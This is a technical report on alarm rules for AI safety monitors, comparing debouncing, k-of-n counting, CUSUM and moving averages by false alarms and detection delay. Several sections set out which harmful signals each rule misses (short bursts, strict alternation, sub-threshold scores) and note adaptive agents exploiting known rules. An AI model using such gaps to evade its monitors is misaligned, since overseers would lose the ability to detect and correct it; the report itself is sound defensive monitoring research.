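# Persistence Requirements in AI Safety Monitors: False Alarms, Missed Bursts and Adaptive Agents

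## What a persistence requirement is and why monitors have one

A persistence requirement is a rule that a monitoring system raises an alarm only after suspicious readings continue, recur or add up, rather than after a single one. Engineers use such rules in car diagnostics, factory quality control and computer security, and some designers of safety monitors for AI systems have adopted them too. The rule prevents false alarms caused by a single stray reading, but it also delays real alarms, so harm that ends quickly can be over before the monitor reacts.

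A chatbot's large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a streaming guard is a classifier that rates the text after each token. In the basic design, which *FreoStream* (2026) sets out formally, the guard classifies every token as safe or unsafe and blocks the rest of the answer at the first unsafe one. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives one such guard's ratings for two answers. On a harmless discussion of 424 tokens, the rating never rose above 0.0036. In a 236-token answer that disguised ridicule with reassuring language, the rating climbed as the suggestions accumulated and passed the limit of 0.5 at token 105, and the guard withheld everything from there on. The stop was reasonable because the guard rates the whole text up to that point, but it depended on a single reading taken at a formatting mark, which means nothing by itself. If one odd token had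 caused the same jump halfway through the harmless answer, the guard would have withheld the second half.

In this report, a *score* is the number the monitor assigns to one token, step or moment, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. A *look* is one occasion on which the monitor produces a score. A *flag* is a look whose score is above the threshold, and an *alarm* is the monitor's decision to stop, block or escalate. In the basic streaming guard, every flag is an alarm. Under a persistence requirement, one flag is not enough. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, a flagged token raises an alarm only if the token before it was also flagged.

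*SentGuard* (2026) describes monitoring schedules ranging from one look per token to a single look at the finished answer. Looking at every token allows the fastest reaction, but the monitor often has to judge half a sentence. If it waits for the finished answer, it has the full context but can no longer interrupt anything. SentGuard itself looks once per sentence. For an AI agent that runs commands or edits files, one look may cover one action.

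A monitor can go wrong by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent during harm (a miss). It can also detect harm late. The *detection delay* is the number of looks between the start of the harmful behaviour and the alarm. The usual measure for false alarms is γ, the average number of looks before one occurs when nothing is wrong. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) works through the standard example from factory quality control, a chart that signals whenever a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. This happens by chance 0.27% of the time, which gives γ ≈ 370. An ideal monitor would have an infinite γ and react at the first harmful look, but in practice improving one usually worsens the other.

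### How false flags add up

Let p be the chance that one look at harmless behaviour produces a flag. If looks are independent, the chance that none of n looks produces a flag is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false flag is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, Gao (2026) computes this chance in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* as 22.6% over five looks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

Twenty looks is a short session. If a guard checks a 424-token answer at every token, even p = 0.1% gives a 35% chance of at least one false flag. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a guard that wrongly flags only about one token in 42,000. Evaluations of streaming guards compound false flags in this way. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time, so a harmless answer passes only if the guard never triggers.

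The formula assumes that the looks are independent, but token scores are not, because two neighbouring looks at a growing text share nearly all of that text. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one false flag can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np is larger). For ten looks, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, the range is 5% to 50%. The chance is lowest when the false flags all fall in the same few sessions and highest when no session has more than one.

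Dependence between looks matters even more for the persistence requirement than for the false-alarm problem it is meant to fix. If looks are independent and p = 5%, two neighbouring looks are both false flags with probability 0.25%, a twentieth of the probability for a single look. But if one unusual phrase raises the scores of the next five tokens together, a second flag is very likely to follow the first, and requiring two in a row removes very few false alarms. How much a persistence requirement helps therefore depends on how false flags cluster, which can't be determined from p.

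The value of p also changes between datasets. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless user messages. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a second harmless pool, which came from a different collection of conversations but was filtered the same way. Gao found a similar shift with monitors that read a model's internal activations. Those thresholds were calibrated on whole cases of ten attempts at one task, so they already accounted for false alarms compounding across attempts. They were meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A designer who chooses a persistence rule from a measured p should expect p to be different after deployment, possibly by a factor of two or three.

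Tokens from the same answer are not independent observations, so measuring a false-alarm rate per session also takes more data than it seems to. Gao calculates that a designer who wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases will raise an alarm needs at least 59 independent harmless cases before any finite threshold qualifies. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the monitor had to abstain.

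### Why rare harm makes most alarms false

Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful answers while raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. Assuming that an alarm is probably right because the monitor has "95% detection, 1% false alarms" ignores how rare harmful answers are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

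If a persistence requirement cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, and lowers detection to 85%, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and 85 true ones, so nearly half of its alarms are real. It also misses 15 harmful answers instead of five. These numbers are invented, but the tradeoff is general. When harm is rare, whether an alarm is credible depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, so designers will be tempted to give up a good deal of detection to lower it.

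Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. In Axelsson's example, a small network writes a million log records a day, and two intrusions leave about ten records each. Even a detector that never misses must keep its false-alarm rate near one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Drawing on studies of plant control rooms, Axelsson added that operators mostly stop believing alarms that are wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same low base rate and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead of reacting to every signal. These are persistence requirements under another name.

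The same arithmetic applies to monitors of language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes the generous assumption that 8% of queries are malicious, yet finds that only 44% of flagged queries would be. A monitor that catches 90% of malicious queries and flags 10% of the rest would produce that figure. *SITO* (2026) measured a commercial text-safety service. At a prevalence of 1%, the observed error rates imply that 18 to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories where the service made any false flags. It made none in three other categories, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-flag rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

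The more agent runs a monitor reviews, the more false alarms people have to read. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor has reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent trajectories (full records of individual runs). At ten million trajectories, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would give human reviewers 10,000 false alarms.

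### Debouncing, hysteresis and latching

The simplest persistence requirement, called debouncing, raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive flags. The term comes from electrical switches. Gingrich explains in *De-bouncing the Mechanical Switch* that the contacts of a pressed switch rebound for a few milliseconds before they settle, and a digital circuit reads the rebounds as several presses. A debouncing circuit or program waits until the rebounds end. The term is now also used for fault monitors, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Event Manager*, part of a software standard for cars, includes both counter-based and time-based debouncing.

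The wait has to suit the length of the disturbance, which people often guess badly. For *A Guide to Debouncing*, Ganssle (2004) pressed 18 kinds of switch 300 times each. Sixteen of them bounced for about 1.6 milliseconds on average and never for more than 6.2. One red button once took 157 milliseconds to settle, and in one test it gave a steady "on" for 81 milliseconds and then a clean "off" for 42 before settling. Ganssle warns in particular against code that accepts two successive equal readings, which is the same two-in-a-row rule that some token monitors use. Tokens differ from switch contacts, but in both cases the rule is only a convention until someone has measured how long the false signals last.

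Engineers often mention hysteresis alongside persistence requirements, but it solves a different problem. A device with hysteresis switches on at one threshold and off at another. For example, a thermostat may start the heating at 18 °C and stop it only at 22 °C, so that the heating does not repeatedly switch on and off around a single temperature. A monitor with hysteresis might start an alarm when the score rises above 0.8 and end it only when the score falls below 0.4. Hysteresis alone would not prevent a single stray reading above 0.8 from starting the alarm.

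Latching keeps an alarm or a suspicion active after the signal has gone, typically until someone resets it. A guard that cuts off an answer latches whether or not its designer planned it, because no further text arrives that could clear the suspicion. For a monitor that watches an agent over many hours, the designer has to choose whether an old flag still counts. Debouncing usually discards earlier flags, because a single check that raises no flag resets the count to zero.

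### The family of rules

Debouncing requires consecutive flags. A *k-of-n rule* relaxes this by raising an alarm when at least k of the last n looks are flags. Other rules use the scores themselves instead of counting flags. A *sliding-window mean* averages the last several scores and compares the average with a threshold. An *exponential moving average* (EMA) also compares an average with a threshold, but gives scores gradually less weight as they age. *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) keeps a running total of evidence that rises with suspicious scores and falls with ordinary ones, but never below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

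SQC Online's *About Control Charts* traces the most popular k-of-n rules to the Western Electric Company. A committee there, formed by Bonnie Small, published a quality control handbook in 1956, according to LIMSWiki's *Control chart*. Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* includes two typical rules. One signals when two of three consecutive measurements lie more than two standard deviations from the centre on the same side, and the other when four of five lie more than one standard deviation from the centre on the same side.

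These factory rules help detect small, lasting shifts, to which SQC Online describes single-point charts as insensitive. Because the rules require repeated readings, they can use thresholds well below the three standard deviations of the single-point rule. Factories use them alongside that rule, and the combination detects more but, as Analyse-it cautions, also raises more false alarms. A guard model that requires two flags in a row at an unchanged threshold detects less and raises fewer false alarms. Whether a persistence requirement improves or reduces detection therefore depends on how the threshold changes and whether a single very high score can still raise an alarm.

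### Three signals that test a rule

These rules respond differently to three kinds of harmful signal. A *burst* is harmful behaviour that ends after a few looks. An *intermittent signal* alternates with normal behaviour. A *sub-threshold signal* raises the monitor's scores, but not as far as the flagging threshold.

The table applies five rules to an invented example of ten looks. Normal behaviour scores 0.1 and the flagging threshold is 0.5. The burst is a single look at 0.9, the intermittent signal alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, and the sub-threshold signal stays at 0.4. At each look, the CUSUM rule adds the score minus 0.25 to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 1.

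| Rule | Burst | Intermittent signal | Sub-threshold signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | alarm at once | alarm at look 2 | no alarm |
| Two consecutive flags | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Three flags in the last five looks | no alarm | alarm at look 6 | no alarm |
| Mean of the last five scores above 0.35 | no alarm | alarm at look 5 | alarm at look 5 |
| CUSUM | no alarm | alarm at look 4 | alarm at look 7 |

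Other settings would change the entries. For example, a burst of two looks would trigger the debounced rule, and a lower alarm height would let CUSUM react to the single look at 0.9. Other gaps come from the form of the rule. A rule that counts flags can miss scores that stay below the threshold, however long they last, unless the designer lowers it. If the rule needs two flags, it can also miss harm that is complete after one look, whatever its other settings.

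How much such a gap matters depends on where the signal comes from. A switch contact bounces for physical reasons that don't depend on the debounce code, so Ganssle could measure the bounces and advise engineers to leave a margin. If harmful behaviour is brief for reasons unrelated to the monitor's rule, a designer can collect examples, measure how long they last, and state what share the rule would catch. That share is no longer a reliable estimate once the monitored party, whether a person writing prompts or an AI agent acting on its own, knows the rule and can adapt to it, because past examples no longer represent future ones. Axelsson expected attacks on detection systems to become more common as more of the systems came into use, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cautions that the guard's performance may degrade under sophisticated, targeted attacks. Against such a party, a designer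 can make more use of a guarantee that covers every signal of a given size or length, including the one least favourable to the monitor.

No one kind of evidence covers all this. Mathematics gives exact false-alarm rates and delays, but only for scores that behave as the model assumes. Its worst-case results limit what any rule can achieve against an informed opponent, but they don't measure how capable real opponents are. Experiments on language-model monitors use measured scores, but mostly on fixed collections of text whose writers were not responding to the rule being tested. Hospital studies and accident investigations concern a different technology, and an investigation covers a single event, but they record how delays and ignored alarms affected people. Misses are the hardest to count in any setting because they produce no alarm. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges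 it cannot yet confidently measure how often its agent monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. Estimates of missed harm therefore depend heavily on tests in which researchers plant the harm themselves.

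## Calculations for rules that count flags

A debounced monitor discards its count whenever a look produces no flag, and this restart makes the rule easy to analyse. Suppose each look produces a flag with probability p, independently of the others, and let Tₖ be the average number of looks until k flags come in a row. To get a run of k, the monitor first needs a run of k−1, which takes Tₖ₋₁ looks on average, and then one more look. With probability p that look is a flag and completes the run. Otherwise the wait starts again from zero and takes another Tₖ looks on average. In symbols:

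Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1−p)Tₖ, which rearranges to Tₖ = (Tₖ₋₁ + 1)/p.

Since T₀ = 0, this gives T₁ = 1/p and T₂ = 1/p + 1/p², and each further flag adds one more power of 1/p. The sum is

Tₖ = (1−pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1−p)).

Tₖ is the mean time between false alarms when p is the chance of a flag on normal behaviour, and the mean detection delay when p is the chance of a flag on harmful behaviour. For a monitor that flags 1% of normal looks and 80% of harmful ones, the average wait on normal behaviour is 100 looks for one flag, 10,100 for two in a row and about 1.01 million for three. On harmful behaviour, the average waits are 1.25, 2.8 and 4.8 looks. Requiring a second consecutive flag therefore makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and delays a real alarm by about one and a half looks, which explains much of the appeal of debouncing.

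The wait for the first false alarm varies widely around its average. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) derives a formula for the moments of this waiting time, which can be used to calculate its standard deviation. For two flags in a row at p = 1%, the standard deviation is almost equal to the mean of 10,100 looks. A false alarm is then about as likely in any stretch of looks as in any other of the same length, and 5% of first false alarms arrive within roughly 520 looks.

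For short sessions, the chance of an alarm within the session is more useful than the mean. *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes* (Drekic and Spivey, 2021) gives a closed-form expression for this chance. In a harmless answer of 424 tokens with p = 1%, a single-flag rule would raise a false alarm 98.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a rule that requires two flags in a row.

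### When flags cluster

These figures assume that looks are independent of each other, which isn't true of token scores. A simple alternative is to let the chance of a flag depend on whether the previous look was flagged. Suppose 1% of normal looks still produce flags, but half of all flags are followed directly by another. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the probability of a flag after an unflagged look must be 0.01 × 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505%.

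Starting from an unflagged look, the first flag now takes 198 looks on average, compared with 100 in the independent case, because the same number of flags arrives in clusters that average two flags. After the first flag, the next look completes the pair half the time and otherwise resets the count to zero. The earlier argument gives T₂ = (198 + 1)/0.5 = 398 looks. The two-flag rule therefore doubles the mean time to a false alarm, compared with a hundredfold increase in the independent case.

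Clustering also weakens the two-flag rule for 424-token answers. When flags cluster, a single-flag rule raises a false alarm in about 88% of these answers and the two-flag rule in about 66%. A designer who correctly measured the 1% flag rate but assumed that flags were independent would have expected 4% for the two-flag rule.

Each additional flag required in a row only about doubles the average wait for a false alarm, to 798 looks for three in a row and 1,598 for four. The monitor would have to require seven in a row to reach the 10,100 looks that two in a row seemed to give. If each look at harmful activity independently has an 80% chance of raising a flag, a run of seven takes 19 looks on average. Harmful flags probably cluster too, which shortens the wait for a long run. If one is followed by another 90% of the time, and the overall rate is still 80%, the average falls to between 13 and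 14 looks, which is still far above the 2.8 for two in a row.

The quantity to measure before choosing k is therefore the chance that a false flag is immediately followed by another. Debouncing works very well when this chance is 1%, as under independence, but does little when it is 50%. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) gives the full distribution of the waiting time under this kind of dependence. The model is still a simplification, since a real cluster of false flags may last as long as the phrase or topic that caused it, in which case the chance of another flag changes with the length of the run so far.

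Quality engineers have long known about this problem. Alwan, Champ and Maragah (1994), in *Study of Average Run Length for Supplementary Runs Rules*, simulated how the factory rules behave when part of each measurement carries over into the next. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, warn that such carry-over can cause many misleading signals unless engineers modify the standard methods. Engineers usually do this by predicting each measurement from earlier ones and monitoring the prediction errors. But this leaves a persistence requirement little to count, because a lasting rise in the score mostly disappears from the errors after the first look. For example, if the prediction carries over nine tenths of the previous score, the rise appears at full size in the first error and at only a tenth of that size in later ones.

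A monitor can also check less often. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that combining data over time reduces both noise and correlation but loses information. The same tradeoff applies to a guard that scores sentences instead of tokens. Two flagged sentences in a row are probably better evidence than two flagged tokens in a row, but waiting for them delays the alarm by at least two sentences.

### Counting k flags among n looks

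A k-of-n rule allows gaps between flags. If looks are independent and each has probability p of being flagged, the binomial formula gives the chance that a window of n looks contains at least k flags. This is the sum of C(n,j) pʲ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to place j flags among n looks. For a three-of-five rule, the chance is about 0.00099%, or one window in 101,500, when p = 1%. On harmful behaviour with p = 80%, it is 94.2%, compared with 51.2% for a rule that requires three flags in three looks.

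The exact average wait for a false alarm is about 173,000 looks, even though one window in 101,500 meets the rule. The wait is longer because neighbouring windows share four of their five looks, so the windows that meet the rule come in groups, and each group is only one alarm. The average is calculated with the Markov chain method, in which one lists the possible recent histories of flags, writes an equation for the expected wait from each, and solves the equations together. The derivation of Tₖ above is the simplest case of this method.

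For a rule that needs two flags among n looks, the mean wait is 1/p + 1/(ps), where s = 1−(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that another flag follows the first within the next n−1 looks. When n = 2, s equals p and the formula reduces to T₂.

The table compares five rules at the same flagging threshold, again assuming that flags are independent and occur on 1% of normal looks and 80% of harmful looks. "Strict alternation" means that every second look is flagged.

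| Rule | Mean looks to a false alarm | Mean detection delay | Alarm under strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 100 | 1.25 | yes |
| Two in a row | 10,100 | 2.8 | no |
| Two of three | 5,125 | 2.6 | yes |
| Three in a row | 1,010,100 | 4.8 | no |
| Three of five | about 173,000 | 3.8 | yes |

Allowing one gap in the two-flag rule doubles the number of false alarms, and allowing two gaps in the three-flag rule multiplies it by almost six. Wider windows produce more false alarms. At p = 1%, two flags among ten looks occur by chance once every 1,256 looks on average, and two among twenty occur once every 675.

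Clustering changes this comparison in favour of the k-of-n rule. In the clustered example, requiring two flags in a row raised a false alarm every 398 looks on average, and requiring two of three raised one every 397. Nearly all the false alarms come from neighbouring flags, which trigger both rules, so allowing a gap adds very few. This holds only if the clusters are unbroken, because a k-of-n rule would also raise alarms on loose groups of false flags with gaps between them.

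### What counting rules cannot detect

A burst of fewer than k looks can't raise an alarm by itself under either kind of rule. When the rule requires two flags in a row, a single harmful look triggers the alarm only if a false flag comes directly before or after it, which has a probability of about 1.6% in the running example. Widening the window in a k-of-n rule only gives false flags more chances to complete the count.

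Rules that require consecutive flags also often miss bursts that are just long enough to trigger them. If a burst lasts two looks and each look has an 80% chance of flagging, the chance of at least one flag is 96%, but the chance of two is only 64%. Of three-look bursts, a single-flag rule catches 99.2% and a rule requiring three flags in a row catches 51.2%. A rule requiring two in a row catches 77% of them, even though its average delay is 2.8 looks, and it catches 94% only once bursts last five looks. The average delay is thus a poor guide to how many short bursts a monitor will catch.

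Strict alternation never produces two flags in a row, so a debounced rule with k of at least 2 never responds to it. A k-of-n rule does respond if its window is wide enough to hold k alternating flags, which requires n to be at least 2k−1. Two-of-three and three-of-five rules just meet this condition, but a three-of-four rule does not.

More generally, a k-of-n rule guarantees an alarm if flags make up more than (k−1)/n of the looks in a stretch that divides into whole windows, because at least one window must then contain k flags. Flags must exceed one third of looks for two of three, two fifths for three of five, one half for two in a row, and two thirds for three in a row. These thresholds apply to flagged looks rather than harmful ones, so a monitor that flags only 80% of harmful looks offers a weaker guarantee against harm.

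None of these rules count scores below the flagging threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a look that scores 0.49 and one that scores 0.01 both add nothing to the count. Changing k or n cannot help, because the scores are discarded before the counting starts. Lowering the threshold can help, but it adds false flags that the counting rule then has to control.

If scores vary from look to look, a counting rule can detect harmful behaviour even when its average score is below the threshold. Factory rules depend on this effect. Suppose the threshold is 1.78 standard deviations above the normal average, and harmful behaviour raises the average score by one standard deviation. The share of looks that flag then rises from 3.7% to 21.7%, and a counting rule will eventually detect the behaviour.

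### Runs rules in factories

Quality engineers call the Western Electric rules "runs rules". Besides the two-of-three and four-of-five rules described earlier, the full set includes an alarm for a single reading beyond three standard deviations and another for eight readings in a row on the same side of the centre. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the different limits make the patterns about equally rare. For example, the probability that two of three readings fall between two and three standard deviations is about 0.3%, close to the probability that one reading falls beyond three.

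A chart that signals when any of several rare patterns appears gives more false alarms than a chart that checks for only one of them. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, used Markov chains to calculate exactly how long charts with these rules run before they signal. Quality engineers call the average the *average run length*; when nothing is wrong, it is the γ of the first section. According to NIST, which takes the figure from Champ and Woodall, adding the rules reduces γ from 371 readings to 91.75, so false alarms become about four times as frequent. Requirements of repeated readings therefore increased false alarms in factories, whereas designers of AI monitors want them to reduce false alarms.

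When a rule is added to a single-reading alarm that stays in force, it can only add alarms or make them earlier. Debouncing replaces the single-reading alarm, so it removes alarms and can never react before look k. "Two of three" can describe either arrangement, but results for one do not carry over to the other.

In *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, Klein studied the control-chart equivalent of debouncing. Klein replaced the single-reading alarm with a rule requiring either two readings in a row or two of three beyond a limit on the same side. For two in a row, the average run length is (1+p)/(2p²), half of T₂ because the chart has both an upper and a lower limit. To make false alarms as frequent as on the original chart, Klein lowered the limit from 3 standard deviations to 1.78 for two in a row and to 1.93 for two of three.

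The next table gives average delays after the process average shifts by one, two or three standard deviations and stays there. Most figures come from *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010), which takes those for the Western Electric rules from earlier tables by Palm. Palm's average run length without a shift is about 95, slightly above Champ and Woodall's. The row for a single reading beyond 2.56 standard deviations follows from the normal distribution and gives a fair comparison because its false-alarm rate is almost the same.

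| Alarm rule | Readings between false alarms | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 | Delay, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 | 370 | 43.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 | 370 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Two of three beyond 1.93 | 370 | 23.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| One reading beyond 2.56 | 96 | 16.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| All four Western Electric rules | 95 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Modified three of five beyond 1.05 | 95 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

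At equal false-alarm rates, a persistence requirement detects small lasting shifts sooner than a single-reading alarm. Klein found this advantage for shifts of up to about 2.6 standard deviations. Above that, the single-reading alarm is faster because the other rules must wait for a second reading. Requiring two flags in three readings is at least as fast as requiring two in a row across the whole range of shifts. Because the two-of-three rule tolerates a gap, it needs a slightly higher threshold to keep the false-alarm rate equal.

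The last two rows compare adding rules to a chart's original alarm with replacing that alarm. The modified rule of Antzoulakos and Rakitzis is the only alarm on its chart, and its false-alarm rate and its delay for a small shift nearly match those of the full Western Electric set. After a large shift, it takes almost twice as long as the full set to signal because it can't signal before the third reading.

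Their modification requires readings between the flags to stay on the same side of the centre line. This makes the rule detect a lasting shift faster, but it also weakens the repair for intermittent signals. If a signal alternates with normal behaviour, about half of the normal readings fall on the other side and break the sequence.

The faster detection comes entirely from the lower threshold. If a designer required two flags in a row but left the limit at three standard deviations, the mean time between false alarms would rise from 370 to about 275,000 readings. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would also rise, from 44 readings to almost 2,000, and for a shift of two, from 6 to 46. Adding a two-flag requirement to a guard model without changing its threshold likewise reduces false alarms but slows detection. The designer could instead make the threshold more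 sensitive and accept a smaller reduction in false alarms. If an average of 100 looks between false alarms was acceptable under the single-flag rule, requiring two in a row would keep that average even if 10.5% of normal looks were flagged. This assumes that flags are independent, and the allowable percentage would be much lower if they clustered.

The table's delays also assume a shift that lasts. If a spike of four standard deviations affects only one reading, the single-reading alarm at 3 responds 84% of the time. The rule requiring two readings in a row beyond 1.78, which has the same mean time between false alarms, responds about 7% of the time, and only when a neighbouring reading happens to be high as well. This agrees with the general advice of Zwetsloot and colleagues that single-reading charts usually detect isolated outliers and temporary shifts better. They add that most research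 has concentrated on lasting shifts. A designer who cites the factory literature to support a persistence requirement is therefore relying on evidence about lasting shifts, the kind of signal that suits the requirement best.

Klein reports that engineers at one plant replaced the three added runs rules with one that required two readings in a row beyond 1.5 standard deviations, because operators had difficulty using several rules at once. The engineers aimed for roughly the same false-alarm rate as before, about one in 92 readings, and did not report that rate as troublesome. But a factory may take a reading only once an hour, while a monitor that scores every token would, at the same rate, interrupt nearly every answer of several paragraphs.

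The main argument for counting flags was simplicity. Klein's two-of-three rule takes 23 readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while an exponential moving average with the same false-alarm rate takes 10. Klein suggested that factories had been slow to adopt such averages partly because the arithmetic seemed too complex for the shop floor, but a program can do it easily. Counting also doesn't seem to add much once the scores have been averaged. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods (2021)* recalculated the performance of a chart that required two successive averages beyond a limit, and an ordinary moving-average chart detected shifts sooner.

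## Calculations for rules that accumulate evidence: CUSUM and moving averages

With a threshold of 0.5, a counting rule treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, even if normal behaviour often produces the first and almost never the second. A designer who adds up the scores instead has to decide how much weight to give each one.

The standard choice is the log-likelihood ratio. The designer divides the probability of a score during harmful behaviour by its probability during normal behaviour and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called the evidence from here on, is positive if the score fits harmful behaviour better and negative if it fits normal behaviour better. Because of the logarithm, evidence from independent looks can be added. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives all its rules from the fact that the average evidence is negative on normal behaviour and positive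 on harmful behaviour. The average on harmful behaviour is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D.

For the monitor that flags 1% of normal looks and 80% of harmful ones, a flag is 80 times as likely under harm, so it adds log 80 ≈ 4.38 units of evidence. A look goes unflagged 20% of the time under harm and 99% of the time otherwise, so an unflagged look adds log(0.20/0.99) ≈ −1.60. Harmful behaviour therefore adds 0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60 ≈ 3.19 units per look on average.

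### Page's running total

A plain running total of evidence would make a bad alarm, because a long normal period would push it far below zero and harmful behaviour would first have to make up the deficit. Page's CUSUM (1954) removes the deficit. If Zₜ is the evidence from look t, the total is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and the monitor raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a height h. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, derive the same total another way. For each possible starting point of the harm, add up the evidence from there to the present, then keep the largest sum. Harm may not have started yet, so the largest sum is never below zero.

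CUSUM also works on bare flags. Suppose h is 8.7, just under the evidence from two flags. Two flags in a row then raise an alarm, as under debouncing. If flags strictly alternate with unflagged looks, the total runs 4.38, 2.78, 7.16, 5.57, 9.95, and the alarm comes at the fifth look, whereas the debounced rule would never raise one. CUSUM gives false alarms only slightly more often, on average about once every 10,000 looks, compared with once every 10,100 for two in a row.

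The usual textbook case for continuous scores is a bell curve. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the normal average, and harmful behaviour raises the average by one, the evidence from a score x is x − 0.5. A score therefore raises the total only if it exceeds an *allowance* of 0.5. In the invented run below, harmful behaviour starts at look 5 and h is 4.

| Look | Score | Evidence | Running total |
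|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.2, alarm |

No score here comes near three standard deviations, and no two neighbouring scores both exceed 1.78, so neither the single-reading chart nor Klein's two-in-a-row rule would have raised an alarm. CUSUM raised one a little sooner than the average delay of about eight looks at this threshold. On a factory chart with 370 readings between false alarms, CUSUM takes about ten readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the same as the exponential moving average.

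### Lorden's criterion and the delay formula

No rule has the shortest average delay for every possible starting time of the harm, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) therefore compares rules by their worst case, with the mean time between false alarms fixed at γ. A rule's worst-case delay is its average delay over the harmful scores when the starting time and the earlier scores are those that delay the alarm most. The best rule has the smallest worst-case delay. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this minimum as γ grows, and *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that CUSUM attains it exactly. Both results assume independent looks and known score distributions for normal and harmful behaviour.

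Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, call this measure of delay somewhat pessimistic. They also describe a later result by Moustakides, in which the measure is the delay that an opponent could force by watching the scores and choosing the worst moment to begin. This opponent controls only the timing and can't change what the harmful scores look like.

CUSUM's average delay is longest when harm begins while the total is zero, since a higher total brings the alarm closer. The total starts at zero, so the worst-case delay equals the average delay when harm begins at the first look. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) adds that this worst-case delay is the same no matter when harm begins. A designer can therefore estimate it by running harmful examples through a freshly started monitor, without searching for an unfavourable history.

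Lorden's approximation for the delay is (log γ)/D. On normal behaviour, the likelihood ratio acts like a gambler's stake in a fair game, with an average of 1, so the chance that it ever grows to eʰ from a given start is at most e⁻ʰ. A new start is possible at every look, and Lorden showed that the mean time between false alarms is then at least eʰ. Setting h = log γ makes this mean time at least γ. During harmful behaviour, the total log-likelihood ratio climbs by about D per look, so it takes about (log γ)/D looks to reach h.

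For a bell curve whose average rises by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2. With γ = 10,000, log γ is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation gives D = 0.5 and a delay of about 18 looks. A quarter of that shift gives D = 0.031 and a delay of about 295 looks, sixteen times as long. Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay much less than weakening the signal does. Raising γ tenfold adds only 4.6 looks to the first delay and 74 to the second.

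The formula is accurate for very large γ but overstates the delay at the values in this example. Setting h to log γ is cautious, and for the shift of one standard deviation it gives a mean time to a false alarm of about 64,000 looks instead of 10,000. If the designer lowers h until the actual mean time is 10,000 in each case, the delays fall to about 15 and 153 looks. The formula also treats D as fixed, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that it fails when an opponent chooses its behaviour to match γ.

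### Capped scores and the shortest detectable burst

Unlike any counting rule with k of at least 2, a CUSUM can raise an alarm after a single look if the score is high enough. With h = 5 and an allowance of 0.5, one score of 5.5 raises an alarm from a total of zero. A CUSUM may therefore seem to need no minimum burst length.

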